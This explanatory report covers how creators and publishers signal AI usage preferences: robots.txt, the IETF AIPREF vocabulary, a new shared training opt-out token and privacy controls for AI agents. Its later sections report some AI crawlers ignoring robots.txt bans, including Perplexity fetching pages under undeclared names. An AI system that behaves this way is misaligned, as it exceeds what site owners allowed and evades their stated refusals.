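# Expressing human preferences to many uncoordinated AI systems at once

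## Why is it hard to tell many AI systems what you want?

Many companies, universities and individuals build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people have preferences about what these systems do. Some do not want a company's AI to learn from their text or pictures. Others want an AI assistant to ask before it spends their money. Engineers, lawyers and social scientists have proposed several ways to express such preferences, but they all face the difficulty that AI developers coordinate with one another only to a limited extent. No office collects a person's preferences and passes them on to every developer, so anyone who wants something from all AI systems has to reach each developer separately or find a channel that many of them read.

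An illustrator might sell prints through her own website, post sketches on Instagram and use an AI assistant for email and travel. She does not want any company to train a model on her drawings, but she does want search engines to list her shop. She would also be glad for a chatbot to describe the shop to a customer, provided the answer links to her site. Her assistant may read her calendar, but it should ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket and share her passport details only with companies that need them for the booking. She also thinks that no AI model should imitate a living artist's style, whoever asks.

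### Three kinds of preference

Her wishes about the drawings are usage preferences, meaning statements that allow or disallow a given use of content or data. To see what she is allowing and refusing, it helps to know how AI companies collect and use web pages.

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and downloads their contents. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) sorts AI crawlers into those that collect training data, those that fetch a page while a user waits for an answer, and those that collect pages for an AI search engine's index. OpenAI has a separate crawler for each job, called GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot, respectively.

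Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In grounding, also called retrieval at answer time, software fetches a page and gives its text to the model along with the user's question. The model answers from both, and its parameters don't change. The draft standard *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) makes the same distinction. It defines AI training as using a file to modify the learned parameters of a generative model, and "AI use" as giving the model a file that the user did not directly provide. The difference matters to the illustrator because a trained model no longer needs her site, while a grounded answer depends on a visit to it and can send her a customer. However, Liu and colleagues point out that a page fetched for an answer may still end up in training data if the company later trains on its logs of user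 conversations.

Website owners usually object through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, and *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, made it a formal standard in 2022. Each group of rules in the file names the crawlers it applies to. A crawler follows the group with its own name or, if there is none, the group marked with an asterisk. If neither exists, no rules apply. Liu and colleagues print a sample file that admits Google's search crawler everywhere, shuts out GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, and bars all other crawlers from a single directory. A new company's training crawler would fall under that last rule and could take nearly the whole site. The owner could instead block every crawler she has not named, but then she would also turn away any search engine she forgot. The underlying problem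 is that robots.txt regulates access, whereas creators now want to control use, as Patringenaru reports in a university account of Liu and colleagues' research.

The illustrator's wishes about her calendar and passport are instructions to AI agents, which are systems that take actions on someone's behalf, such as booking a flight, without supervision at each step. She deals directly with one agent, the orchestrator, which passes parts of the task to other agents and tools. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trip. The orchestrator reads the user's calendar and hands the booking to a software travel agent, which sends the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent. The hotel's agent affects the user more than it serves her, and she may never learn that it exists.

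Kochar and colleagues group the instructions people may want to give agents by subject: whether an agent may be present at all, what it may collect, what may happen to the data afterwards, whether it may stay on after the task, and which decisions it may take alone. The illustrator might accept an AI feature in her drawing software but not want it running in the background. Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products and found that companies already offer some of these controls. Whether an instruction is a usage preference depends on what she asks for, not where she says it, so if she refuses training on her chats through her assistant's settings, she is still stating a usage preference.

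The illustrator's opinion about imitating living artists is a view on how AI models should behave towards everyone, so it belongs to neither group. Kochar and colleagues leave such matters out of their scheme, and note that a system can respect all of a user's privacy choices and still undermine her autonomy with leading or suggestive answers. Such views are harder to accommodate because they concern what other people may get from a model. A neighbour who wants a birthday card in the style of a favourite cartoonist also has an opinion on imitation, and it is not obvious why the illustrator's should count for more.

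### Four steps from a wish to its effect

Any method of conveying preferences has to include four steps. Someone must express the preference in a form the recipient can interpret. The preference must then reach each system that should act on it, a step called routing. If several people have stated preferences about the same thing, someone must combine them into one decision. Finally, the recipient must honour the result.

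*Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller 2026), a policy brief for the think tank Open Future, similarly separates the vocabulary of preferences, the mechanisms that attach them to content, and enforcement. It has no separate layer for combining different people's preferences. This hardly matters when someone doesn't want a model trained on one picture, but combining may be the hardest part when people have views about how a model treats everybody.

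A method can succeed at one step and fail at the next, and many people get stuck at expressing their preference. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt, though 75% wanted to block AI crawlers. *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use* (Hingle, 2026) describes the respondents as mostly illustrators and digital artists, recruited through Discord and professional networks. They were therefore already online. Of the eight website builders the researchers examined, four gave customers no way to change robots.txt. Only Squarespace had a dedicated setting for blocking AI crawlers, and 17% of the Squarespace users in the researchers' sample of artist websites had turned it on. The gap between 75% and 17% is large, but it is only a rough measure of how many wishes go unexpressed, because the survey respondents and the website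 owners were not necessarily the same people.

Even if the illustrator finds the switch, her refusal covers only her own website. The sketches she posted on Instagram sit on a server whose robots.txt she does not control, and Hingle notes that opt-out signals do not follow work once it leaves the creator's site. With agents, passing on a preference is hard for a different reason. A web browser can attach a privacy preference to every request, because every request starts there. Kochar and colleagues contrast this with a chain of agents, where data passes from one agent to the next and the user typically knows only the first.

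Combining can go wrong even when every message arrives. Say the illustrator allows training on a drawing because she would like models to know her work, while the magazine that commissioned it disallows training. Keller and Thomson propose a default procedure for such conflicts:

- if any statement disallows the use, the result is "disallowed";
- otherwise, if any statement allows it, the result is "allowed";
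- otherwise the preference is "unknown".

The magazine therefore wins. The procedure always produces an answer, which is useful in software, though the illustrator may well find the answer unfair. It also assumes that one option is clearly more restrictive. In a dispute over how blunt a model should be with people who ask for criticism, neither side is asking for less use of anything, so the rule doesn't apply.

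AI systems may also not honour the preferences they receive. Koster and colleagues describe the rules in robots.txt as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor", and Keller and Thomson let the recipient choose whether to follow a preference. When Liu and colleagues tested crawlers on their own websites, those of most large AI companies complied, but ByteDance's did not, so even a perfectly written file would not have protected an illustrator's site from it.

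Standards writers divide the work in much the same way. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on AI preferences. Keller and Thomson's draft for the group covers what a preference can express and how to combine several preferences, while a companion IETF draft covers only how to convey preferences with content. According to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, the group's charter excludes technical enforcement, authentication of crawlers, registries of preferences and auditing of AI training. Other people will have to supply those parts even if the group finishes all its planned work.

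### Counting the messages

Even if everyone understood and respected a preference, delivering it to each recipient separately would take a lot of work. If 1,000 people each notify 50 developers, they send 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 notices. If the people and developers all connect to one shared channel, they need only 1,000 + 50 = 1,050 connections. In general, *n* people and *m* developers need *n* × *m* separate notices but only *n* + *m* connections to a channel. When a fifty-first developer appears, the 1,000 people must send another 1,000 notices if they write individually, but a shared channel needs only one more connection.

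These figures understate the work of each person writing individually, since they assume that she has one item to protect and never changes her mind. The Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for rightsholders, argues in *Why AI Opt-Out Systems Don’t Work* that works often exist in many places online, which makes it nearly impossible to mark every copy. If each of the 1,000 people has a picture in ten places and must raise each copy with each developer, 50,000 notices become 500,000. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that respondents to a British government consultation made the same complaint about opting out across many platforms and copies. Rasin (2025) compares the position with music, where a musician must get a licence before reworking another's song. Under an opt-out rule, the songwriter would instead have to find every use.

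Publishers already write something close to individual notices when they name crawlers one by one in robots.txt files. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, tracks 63 named crawlers and other automated visitors across about 500 publishers. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that about half of the publishers block none of the 63, and about a quarter block more than twenty. About 38% block OpenAI's GPTBot, but only 13% block DeepSeek's crawler and 6% the one listed for xAI's Grok. Some of these publishers may have licensed their work to one company and not to another. It seems at least as likely that many listed only the crawlers they knew about, and the file doesn't indicate whether a crawler was left out deliberately or by oversight.

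The IPTC also counts at least ten independent mechanisms by which publishers can refuse AI training, so there is no single shared channel. If all 1,000 people and all 50 developers had to use ten channels to be sure of reaching each other, they would need 10,500 connections. That is still far fewer than the 50,000 needed for direct notices, and each person makes ten connections instead of sending 50 notices. But each person has to learn ten mechanisms and keep them up to date, instead of one.

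People have tried several ways to cut the number of messages. A signal is a usage preference that software can read, attached to a web page, file or message so that whoever collects the item can also find the preference. A registry is a central database where a person records a preference once and many companies look it up. Agent protocols, the shared formats in which AI agents exchange messages with tools and with each other, can carry a person's instructions alongside the data. In collective bargaining, an organisation negotiates for many people, so a developer deals with one counterpart instead of thousands.

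### What a shared channel needs

A channel of any of these types needs a common vocabulary, or the parties will attach different meanings to the same word. Keller compared the vocabularies in circulation at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all had a category for AI training, but they defined "search" differently and agreed even less about grounding. Google-Extended, a name site owners can use in robots.txt, governs both the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini apps, according to the trade news site PPC Land. An illustrator who refuses training but welcomes answers that link to her work therefore cannot use it to express that preference. The training opt-out that four large AI companies agreed to share in October 2026 will have the same limitation at Google, where it will also cover Gemini grounding, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic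 back one AI training opt-out*.

The vocabulary also has to cover cases where no preference is stated. Keller and Thomson treat a missing preference as "unknown" and don't say what a developer should then do. An opt-out rule lets the developer go ahead until someone refuses, while an opt-in rule makes it wait until someone agrees. Half of the IPTC's publishers block nobody, and most of the surveyed artists were unaware of robots.txt, so the choice of default probably determines the outcome in more cases than any signal does.

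Recipients also need a way to identify the declaring party, meaning whoever states the preference. Keller and Thomson caution that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server. That server may belong to the illustrator, her gallery or a site that copied her work, so the declaring party may not be the author. The uncertainty is greater among agents, because an agent far down the chain may not know which user the task is for. If a channel accepts preferences without checking who sent them, a stranger can give permission to use the illustrator's drawings. Requiring proof of authorship brings back some of the effort that the channel was meant to save.

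Developers also need a reason to comply. Web privacy offers a fair precedent, which Kochar and colleagues recount. The Platform for Privacy Preferences let websites declare their data practices in a form that browsers could read, but nobody enforced it and few adopted it. Do Not Track, a message by which a browser asked sites not to follow the user around the web, relied on self-regulation and also failed. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, is technically just as simple, a single line that the browser adds to each request. But Californian law gives people the right to use it to opt out of the sale and sharing of their data. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions over it, and compliance is slowly improving.

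## How can a website refuse AI training at many companies with one instruction?

Website owners usually refuse AI training by naming each company's crawler in robots.txt. This list becomes outdated whenever a company launches a new training crawler, and owners then have to learn that the crawler exists, look up its exact name and add it to the file.

Because robots.txt regulates access rather than use, a company could also fetch a page for its search engine and later train a model on the same copy. Google partly addressed this by creating Google-Extended, a name that refers to certain uses of pages fetched by Google's ordinary crawlers, rather than to a separate crawler. But only Google acts on it, so site owners have one more name to learn.

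*The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a paper for a 2024 workshop on controlling AI crawlers, suggested two ways for a website to refuse crawling for a particular purpose rather than by a particular crawler. One was to add a new kind of line to the format, such as "disallow-ai" followed by a path. The other was to let the line that normally names a crawler name a category, such as "SEARCH" or "GENAI". Engineers have since developed versions of both. The Internet Engineering Task Force's AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) has spent most of its time on the first, and four large AI companies have now backed a version of the second.

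### A vocabulary for two uses

AIPREF began work in early 2025. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) traces the group partly to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise to follow machine-readable preferences. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, says that people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have been active in the group and that OpenAI has contributed little. Keller explains that the group writes of "preferences" rather than "opt-outs" because in European copyright law an opt-out belongs to the rightsholder, while anyone who holds content can state a preference. Whether a preference has legal effect depends on the country.

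The August 2026 version of Keller and Thomson's vocabulary draft lets a declaring party allow a use, disallow it or leave it out, in which case the preference is unknown. It defines only two uses, AI training and search, and AI training covers only models that generate synthetic content. Training an image generator on the illustrator's drawings would count, and so would fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Training a spam filter on her text would not, because a spam filter does not generate content.

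Search means using a file in an application whose main purpose is to select files and direct people to them. The results must link to the place where the search engine found the file, and any excerpts must help people judge whether the result is relevant. The definition excludes summaries but includes translating an excerpt or reading it aloud. Permission for search also covers processing inside the application, including training AI models, if the models and their output are used only for that kind of search. If the illustrator allows search but refuses training, a search company could still use her drawings to train a model that ranks its results.

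Other versions of the draft also define "AI use", the category that would cover grounding, but the August version doesn't. An AI summary at the top of a results page isn't training, and it isn't search under the August definition either, so an owner can't use this vocabulary to allow or refuse it.

Keller and Thomson give each use a short label, and the illustrator's refusal becomes the string "train-ai=n". She could write "train-ai=n, search=y" to also welcome search engines. Only "y" and "n" count, so "train-ai=no" leaves her preference unknown. A capital letter in a label, as in "Train-AI=n", makes the whole string unreadable, and every preference in it becomes unknown. If a label appears twice in one string, the last value counts. Where developers treat unknown as permission, a typing mistake would undo a refusal, and the owner would receive no error message. Most owners would probably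 be safer if their website builder wrote the string for them.

### How the preference reaches a crawler

The companion draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), proposes two ways to attach the string to content. The first is a header, a line of information that a server sends with a page or file. The server would add "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to each response. This works for pictures and documents as well as web pages, and the owner can set it differently for each file.

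The other way is a new kind of line in robots.txt. The illustrator might write:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /private/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

The "Allow" and "Disallow" lines specify which pages crawlers may fetch, and the last two lines specify how developers may use them. Here crawlers may fetch everything outside the private folder. Developers may train on the press folder but not on the rest of the site, because the rule with the longest matching path applies. Files in the private folder have no usage preference, since no crawler should fetch them.

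A new refusal takes time to work. Crawlers may keep a copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, and a changed preference applies to a page only after a crawler has fetched both the new robots.txt and the page again. It does not apply to copies that a developer already holds.

Crawlers can reuse one copy of robots.txt for a day, so a low percentage of requests for the file doesn't show that they ignored it. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites figures from ScalePost, a company that tracked more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about 1 billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 a day for each property on average.

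A server's header and its robots.txt file can state conflicting preferences, for example if the header allows training on a drawing and robots.txt disallows it. Keller and Thomson's rule that the most restrictive statement wins settles these cases too. Recipients apply the rule to each use separately, so a conflict over training doesn't affect search. If two "Content-Usage" lines in robots.txt conflict over the same path, the refusal stands. Access rules favor permission instead, so a crawler may fetch a page when an "Allow" and a "Disallow" line name the same path.

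The rule gives anyone who can attach a statement to a file something close to a veto over its use. But it is only a default, which applies when the recipient has no other way to settle the conflict. Keller and Thomson expect a contract to override a signal, for example, so a newspaper that has sold training rights to one developer can keep its general refusal in place for everyone else. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record two participants asking for preferences detailed enough to take account of such private agreements.

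An owner who has already named twenty crawlers would have to add the new "Content-Usage" line to those crawlers' groups as well as the asterisk group, or the crawlers would find no preference. Existing software may also miss the line. According to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026), the program Google uses to read robots.txt discards any line it does not recognise.

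### One name for all AI training

Kevin Kelley, a technical lead for standards at Anthropic, submitted a different design to the IETF on 30 October 2026. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, keeps the existing lines of robots.txt and puts a policy token, a name that stands for a purpose, where a crawler's name would normally go. Rijo reproduces the example from the draft:

```
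User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line applies the rules below it to AI training. No crawler has the name in that line, so the group does not change which pages any crawler may fetch. Every path on a site begins with a slash, so the single slash in the second line refuses training on the whole site. The third line makes an exception for the press kit.

For example, a logo stored at /press-kit/logo.png matches both rules. The longer rule applies, and "/press-kit/" is eleven characters long while "/" is one, so the owner has allowed training on the logo. A drawing at /drawings/fox.png matches only "/", so the owner still refuses training on it. Crawlers already use this longest-match method to decide which pages they may fetch.

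Existing crawlers can read the token because their software can already work out whether the rules allow a given combination of name and path. A developer can run the same check twice, once with the crawler's name to decide whether to fetch the page, and once with the token to find out whether the owner allows training. Cooper regards this as the design's main advantage over the attachment draft. The developer also has to store the answer with the page and keep refused pages out of its training sets, which is harder than reading the answer and may be why companies with working parsers still need months.

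Developers must also depart from the usual procedure by never letting the token fall back on the group marked with an asterisk, Sasson reports. Otherwise, an owner who opened a site to all crawlers years ago would now appear to have approved AI training. For the same reason, a site that blocks every crawler through the asterisk group has stated no preference about training, and Kelley notes that this is true of every robots.txt file that existed when he wrote the draft. Any owner who wants to refuse training therefore has to add the new group.

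The token also does not restrict crawling. *One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026) points out that a training crawler may still request a page whose owner has refused training, though the developer is free to skip it. Owners who object to the traffic itself still need rules for individual crawlers or a block on their servers. But a preference about use can apply no matter which crawler fetched the page, so it can also cover training on pages fetched by a company's search crawler.

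How much work the token saves depends on how many developers look for it. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, which is one of more than a thousand that individuals submit each year. AIPREF may adopt it, merge it with the attachment draft or leave it aside. Cooper thinks the working group's decision may hardly matter, because the token could become the standard in practice if the largest AI companies read it and site owners start to write it.

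### What each company has promised

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the day Kelley submitted the draft. Kelley also wrote to the working group's mailing list that Anthropic had started to implement it. The companies' dates and terms differ.

| Company | When it will act on the token | What a refusal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Training, and also grounding in Gemini Apps and on Vertex AI unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended |
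| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Training; owners set grounding separately |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months", announced 30 October 2026 | Training of "foundational" generative AI; existing crawler rules still apply |
| Anthropic | Work has begun; no completion date | Training |
| Meta | No commitment | – |

Phillips found on 28 November 2026 that the token did not yet fully work across the four companies, so an owner who adds it now still needs the old list of crawler names. Using the token will therefore mean slightly more work for at least a few months.

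The three companies that published announcements gave much the same reason for their support. Rijo quotes Google as wanting to spare owners from "managing separate instructions for every AI developer", and Microsoft likewise cited the complexity of different platforms' settings. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as a voluntary, practical step toward an open web and encourages other providers to join. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences, Abu-Fadel reports, but Meta has not committed to this method.

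Google's terms are the least convenient for the illustrator. If her robots.txt file contains the token and no rule for Google-Extended, Google will treat Google-Extended as blocked too, and Gemini Apps will no longer draw on her shop's pages. She could explicitly allow Google-Extended, but Sasson finds no way in Google's documentation to refuse training and keep grounding. Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which write answers from web pages, have a separate opt-out in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* presented its new controls and mentioned the company's talks with regulators such as Britain's competition authority.

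Microsoft lets a site owner refuse training through the token and separately set a grounding preference for each page, with "allow" as the default. A third setting, DisallowExtended, lets Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, draw on a page but withholds it from the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. None of these choices affects ordinary Bing results. This arrangement is closer than Google's to what the illustrator wants, though Microsoft warns that refusing grounding can make a site less visible in AI answers.

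Microsoft also lets owners set a training preference for a single page, which overrides robots.txt. Suppose the illustrator refuses training for her whole site but allows it on one page. Microsoft would treat training on that page as allowed, whereas a developer that followed AIPREF's default rule would treat it as disallowed. Keller and Thomson's draft permits such local methods of settling conflicts, so Microsoft would not be breaking its rules.

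Sites that use Microsoft's older controls will need to replace them in early 2027. In 2023, Microsoft's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* extended two existing page tags, NoCache and NoArchive, to limit use of a page's content in Bing's chatbot and in AI training. Reports differ on when the tags will stop serving this purpose. Abu-Fadel gives 1 February 2027, but Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, sets out the timeline from Microsoft's announcement, in which Microsoft starts to honour the new preferences on 1 February and owners who rely on the old tags have until 1 March to replace them. Sasson and Phillips also give March as the end date. A temporary grounding setting will open to these owners on 15 December 2026 and expire on 30 September 2027.

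Sasson explains that once Microsoft detects a new training or grounding preference on a site, it ignores the old tags everywhere on that site. The shared token probably counts as such a preference, so a publisher who adds it to refuse training could lose an older refusal of grounding on thousands of pages. Sasson advises site owners to convert every tagged page before they set any new preference.

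OpenAI will keep its present crawler rules alongside the token, but it has not explained which it will follow if an owner allows GPTBot and refuses training through the token, or the reverse. The scope of its promise, which concerns "foundational generative AI training", is also unclear. It may be narrower than AIPREF's definition, which includes any use of a file that modifies a generative model's parameters, and may exclude fine-tuning, for example. The company has promised details when it puts the token into effect.

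### Uses at answer time

For a news publisher, grounding may matter more than training. A model trained last year has no information about this morning's council vote, but a chatbot can fetch the newspaper's article and produce a summary that may replace a visit to the site. The token does not affect grounding. Abu-Fadel notes that retrieval at answer time has become an important part of some licensing deals between publishers and AI companies.

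AIPREF has tried for more than a year to agree on a preference for such uses. After a design meeting in London in 2025, participants believed they were near consensus, although they had rushed this part of the discussion. According to Open Future (2026), two positions then turned out to be irreconcilable, and the draft's editors decided to keep a broad category for inference (the use of a finished model). They later renamed the category "AI use".

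The group then failed to reach consensus in its last call, the stage at which members check that a draft is ready to move forward. By March 2026 the chairs were asking for a "minimum viable product", and the editors had removed the disputed terms on AI output. IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated record of that month's meeting, also reports that some participants feared a search engine could demand consent to AI training as a condition of being listed. A preference that separates search from training would help, but search engines now use AI in so many places that the group struggled to define the boundary. The chairs suggested that members describe how a company uses or displays content, and focus less on whether AI is involved.

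A preference about how content is displayed might work better than another attempt to define "AI use". A publisher who objects to chatbots usually objects to a particular result, such as a summary that makes a visit unnecessary, and wouldn't mind if a search engine used a language model to rank links. A display preference could refuse the summary and allow the ranking. In the IETF's *AI Preferences Working Group Materials*, the minutes of a 2026 meeting include a proposal to replace the search category with display-based preferences, and a participant calls grounding and summaries "the central issue". By November, Cooper reports, the group had provisionally settled most of the search definition but was still arguing about grounding.

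A serious objection to giving site owners a broad refusal is that it could also block the summaries, translations and AI assistants that people use to reach knowledge, as Digital Medusa's *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy* warns. A refusal of all "AI use" could stop a reader from having an assistant translate a public page, which few owners would think to forbid. Keller and Thomson's exemption for translation and text-to-speech would not help this reader, because it applies only to titles and excerpts in search results. The newsletter adds that the debate has overlooked small and open-source developers. Neither point counts much against the token, which covers only training. But they suggest that a future grounding preference should distinguish an assistant that helps someone read a page from a product that republishes its contents.

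Cooper complains that the token has no counterpart for search. Google and Microsoft run nearly all web search, and both have agreed to read the token, so they could have let owners allow search and refuse AI training in one place. Kelley's design could easily add a search token, since it assigns one token to each purpose and AIPREF has already defined search. Under that definition, the token would allow links and short excerpts but not summaries. Google and Microsoft would then have to decide whether their AI-written answers count as search, which they can avoid while the only shared preference concerns training.

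### Objections from publishers

SPUR, a coalition that sets technical standards for publishers, objects that the companies backed a draft before the IETF had reviewed it. Its technical lead, Alex Springer, told the trade outlet Digiday that this was "the antithesis" of the standards process. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the BBC, Sky News and The Telegraph founded SPUR at the start of 2026, and more than 20 other publishers have since joined (Tobitt, 2026, *SPUR publishes ‘common language’ for tracking AI use of publisher content*).

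The history of robots.txt weakens this objection. Crawlers followed the format for 28 years before the IETF made it a formal standard, and nobody needs the IETF's permission to read a file in a new way. But publishers have lost some bargaining power. In the working group, they could hold out for a grounding preference in the same package. The companies have now adopted the part they could agree on, so they have less reason to compromise on the rest.

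Springer also objects that, as he reads the draft, training is permitted until a publisher opts out. A site without the token has stated no preference, but a developer that trains on every page without a refusal is treating silence as permission. His objection is to the companies' choice of default, which a different file format wouldn't change.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with online publishers, called the token "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The token is on the illustrator's server, and a developer that downloads her drawings from an archive never visits that server. The developer could look up the site's current preferences before training, but none of the four has promised to do this for data it gets elsewhere.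 On 6 November, someone raised a related question on the IETF group's mailing list, asking who is bound when robots.txt is read and for how long. Bannister still sees some value in the token as one more tool among many.

The working group has not finished any of this work. On the same day, its co-chair Mark Nottingham circulated a draft agenda for a meeting in San Francisco and a poll about another in February 2027. So the companies may start to honour the token before AIPREF has decided what to do with it.

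### Other formats

Several other formats serve the same purpose. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets a site reserve its rights over text and data mining in a separate file, a header or a page's code. C2PA, a system that records where a file came from in signed metadata, can also hold a statement about AI training. IPTC's *The IETF AI Preferences Design Team workshop* mentions a data-mining vocabulary that the news standards body drew up with the PLUS Coalition in 2023, which photographers can embed in a picture's metadata. A proposal on the IETF website for a file named ai.txt would combine usage preferences with licensing terms and attribution, and IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) offers another set of categories for training and search. Unlike instructions kept on a server, embedded metadata can travel with a copy of the file. However, Illyes and Thomson point out that each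 type of file may need its own method and that plain text has no standard one. Adoption is a difficulty even for robots.txt, the most established of these formats, since about half of the publishers in IPTC's survey block none of the tracked crawlers with it. IPTC has said that it may change its vocabulary to match whatever the IETF agrees, which would leave publishers with one fewer set of terms to learn.

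## Do AI companies follow these signals, and what makes them do so?

No technical barrier stops a developer from ignoring robots.txt or any of the formats built on it. The designers of web privacy signals faced the same problem earlier and tried three times to solve it.

### Three privacy signals

Under the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a browser could compare a website's stated data practices with what its user was willing to accept. The comparison relied on the site describing its practices honestly, and Kochar and colleagues attributed P3P's failure to the lack of enforcement.

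With Do Not Track, the browser instead sent the site the user's request not to be tracked. This signal also failed, because sites could lose advertising revenue by honouring the request and faced no penalty for ignoring it.

Global Privacy Control works in almost the same way. The browser sends the line "Sec-GPC: 1" with every request and makes the same preference available to programs running on the page. A site can also publish a small file to announce that it complies. The important change is that Californian law recognises the signal as an opt-out, so businesses covered by that law must honour it. Attorneys general in three states have reprimanded companies over it. From 2027 California will also require every browser to include the signal, which should help people who would never install an extra tool.

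Even with this backing, compliance has been slow to improve, though the law is easier to enforce than a rule about AI training would be. An investigator can visit a shop's website with the signal switched on and see whether the page still passes data to advertisers, but visiting a website doesn't show what a model was trained on.

### What server logs show

Researchers can check whether crawlers stay off pages that robots.txt puts off limits. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, recorded about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites run by their university over 40 days in early 2025. They also tested four versions of robots.txt on one busy site, for two weeks each. The baseline version put three addresses off limits. The second specified a 30-second wait between pages for all bots, the third limited most bots to a single folder, and the fourth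 put the whole site off limits to most bots.

The researchers then scored each bot from 0 to 100%. Under the 30-second rule, the score was the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. Under the total ban, it was the share of requests that were for robots.txt, the only file the bot was still allowed to read.

| Crawler | Had its operator promised to follow robots.txt? | Wait 30 seconds | One folder only | Total ban |
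|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon stayed out completely under the ban. Those from Perplexity and ByteDance, which had not promised to follow robots.txt, mostly came in. An earlier, smaller test by Liu and colleagues had a similar result, with six of the seven AI crawlers that visited their site following robots.txt as promised.

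Applebot's apparent violation may have been consistent with Apple's published guidance, which says that Applebot follows the rules for Google's crawler when a file names that crawler but not Apple's. The test files allowed Googlebot everywhere and didn't mention Applebot. A site owner who meant to shut Apple out would still have failed, so a company can follow its own policy and defeat the owner's purpose. It is harder to explain why OpenAI's two bots complied so poorly with the one-folder rule when they obeyed the ban.

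Compliance averaged 62% for the delay, 31% for the single folder and 26% for the ban across all types of bot. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots obey stricter rules less, but I would be wary of the comparison...

Many bots already waited 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to, and a bot that visited only once counted as complying with the delay.

The experiment was also limited to one site. The university exempted eight bots, including Google's and Microsoft's main crawlers, so the results provide no evidence about two of the four companies that back the shared training token. The experiment could also score only bots that gave a name. Many anonymous scrapers use headless browsers, which run without a screen, and these scored 1% under the ban.

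In the total-ban test, 15 of 47 bots never fetched robots.txt. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week, although Google's guideline is to check every 24 hours. So a site owner who adds a refusal today may wait more than a day for it to reach every bot.

The ScalePost figure that Abu-Fadel cites, that 0.15% of about one billion requests were for robots.txt, shows how often crawlers requested the file, not whether they obeyed it. A crawler that reads robots.txt once and then downloads 666 pages the file allows has obeyed every rule, yet only 0.15% of its requests were for robots.txt. If another crawler reads the file before every page and ignores it each time, half of its requests are for robots.txt. To measure obedience, a researcher has to compare the pages a crawler took with the rules in force at the time.

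Compliance can also change when a company rewrites its policy. In early 2025, OpenAI's promise to follow robots.txt covered ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches a page while a user waits for an answer. By August 2026, the company's documentation said that robots.txt may not apply to that bot. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports new data in which the bot reached sites that had disallowed it. One argument for the change is that asking ChatGPT to open a page is much like opening it in a browser. But if site owners relied on the earlier promise, their robots.txt rules for the bot may now have no effect.

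In August 2025, Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, documented that Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a consent and payment protocol, Perplexity did this under undeclared names and from changing networks. A log analysis that counts only declared crawlers would miss such visits.

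Server logs are even less help with the training token. The token doesn't restrict crawling, so the owner's log looks the same whether the company keeps its promise or breaks it.

### Copies from elsewhere

Many developers don't collect all their training data themselves. Some download an archive such as Common Crawl, which leaves no trace in the original sites' logs. Other collections contain only links. LAION-5B, the best-known example, lists almost six billion pictures with their descriptions, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures. Those downloads reach the servers that hold the pictures, but they may come years after someone compiled the list, and under whatever name the downloader chooses.

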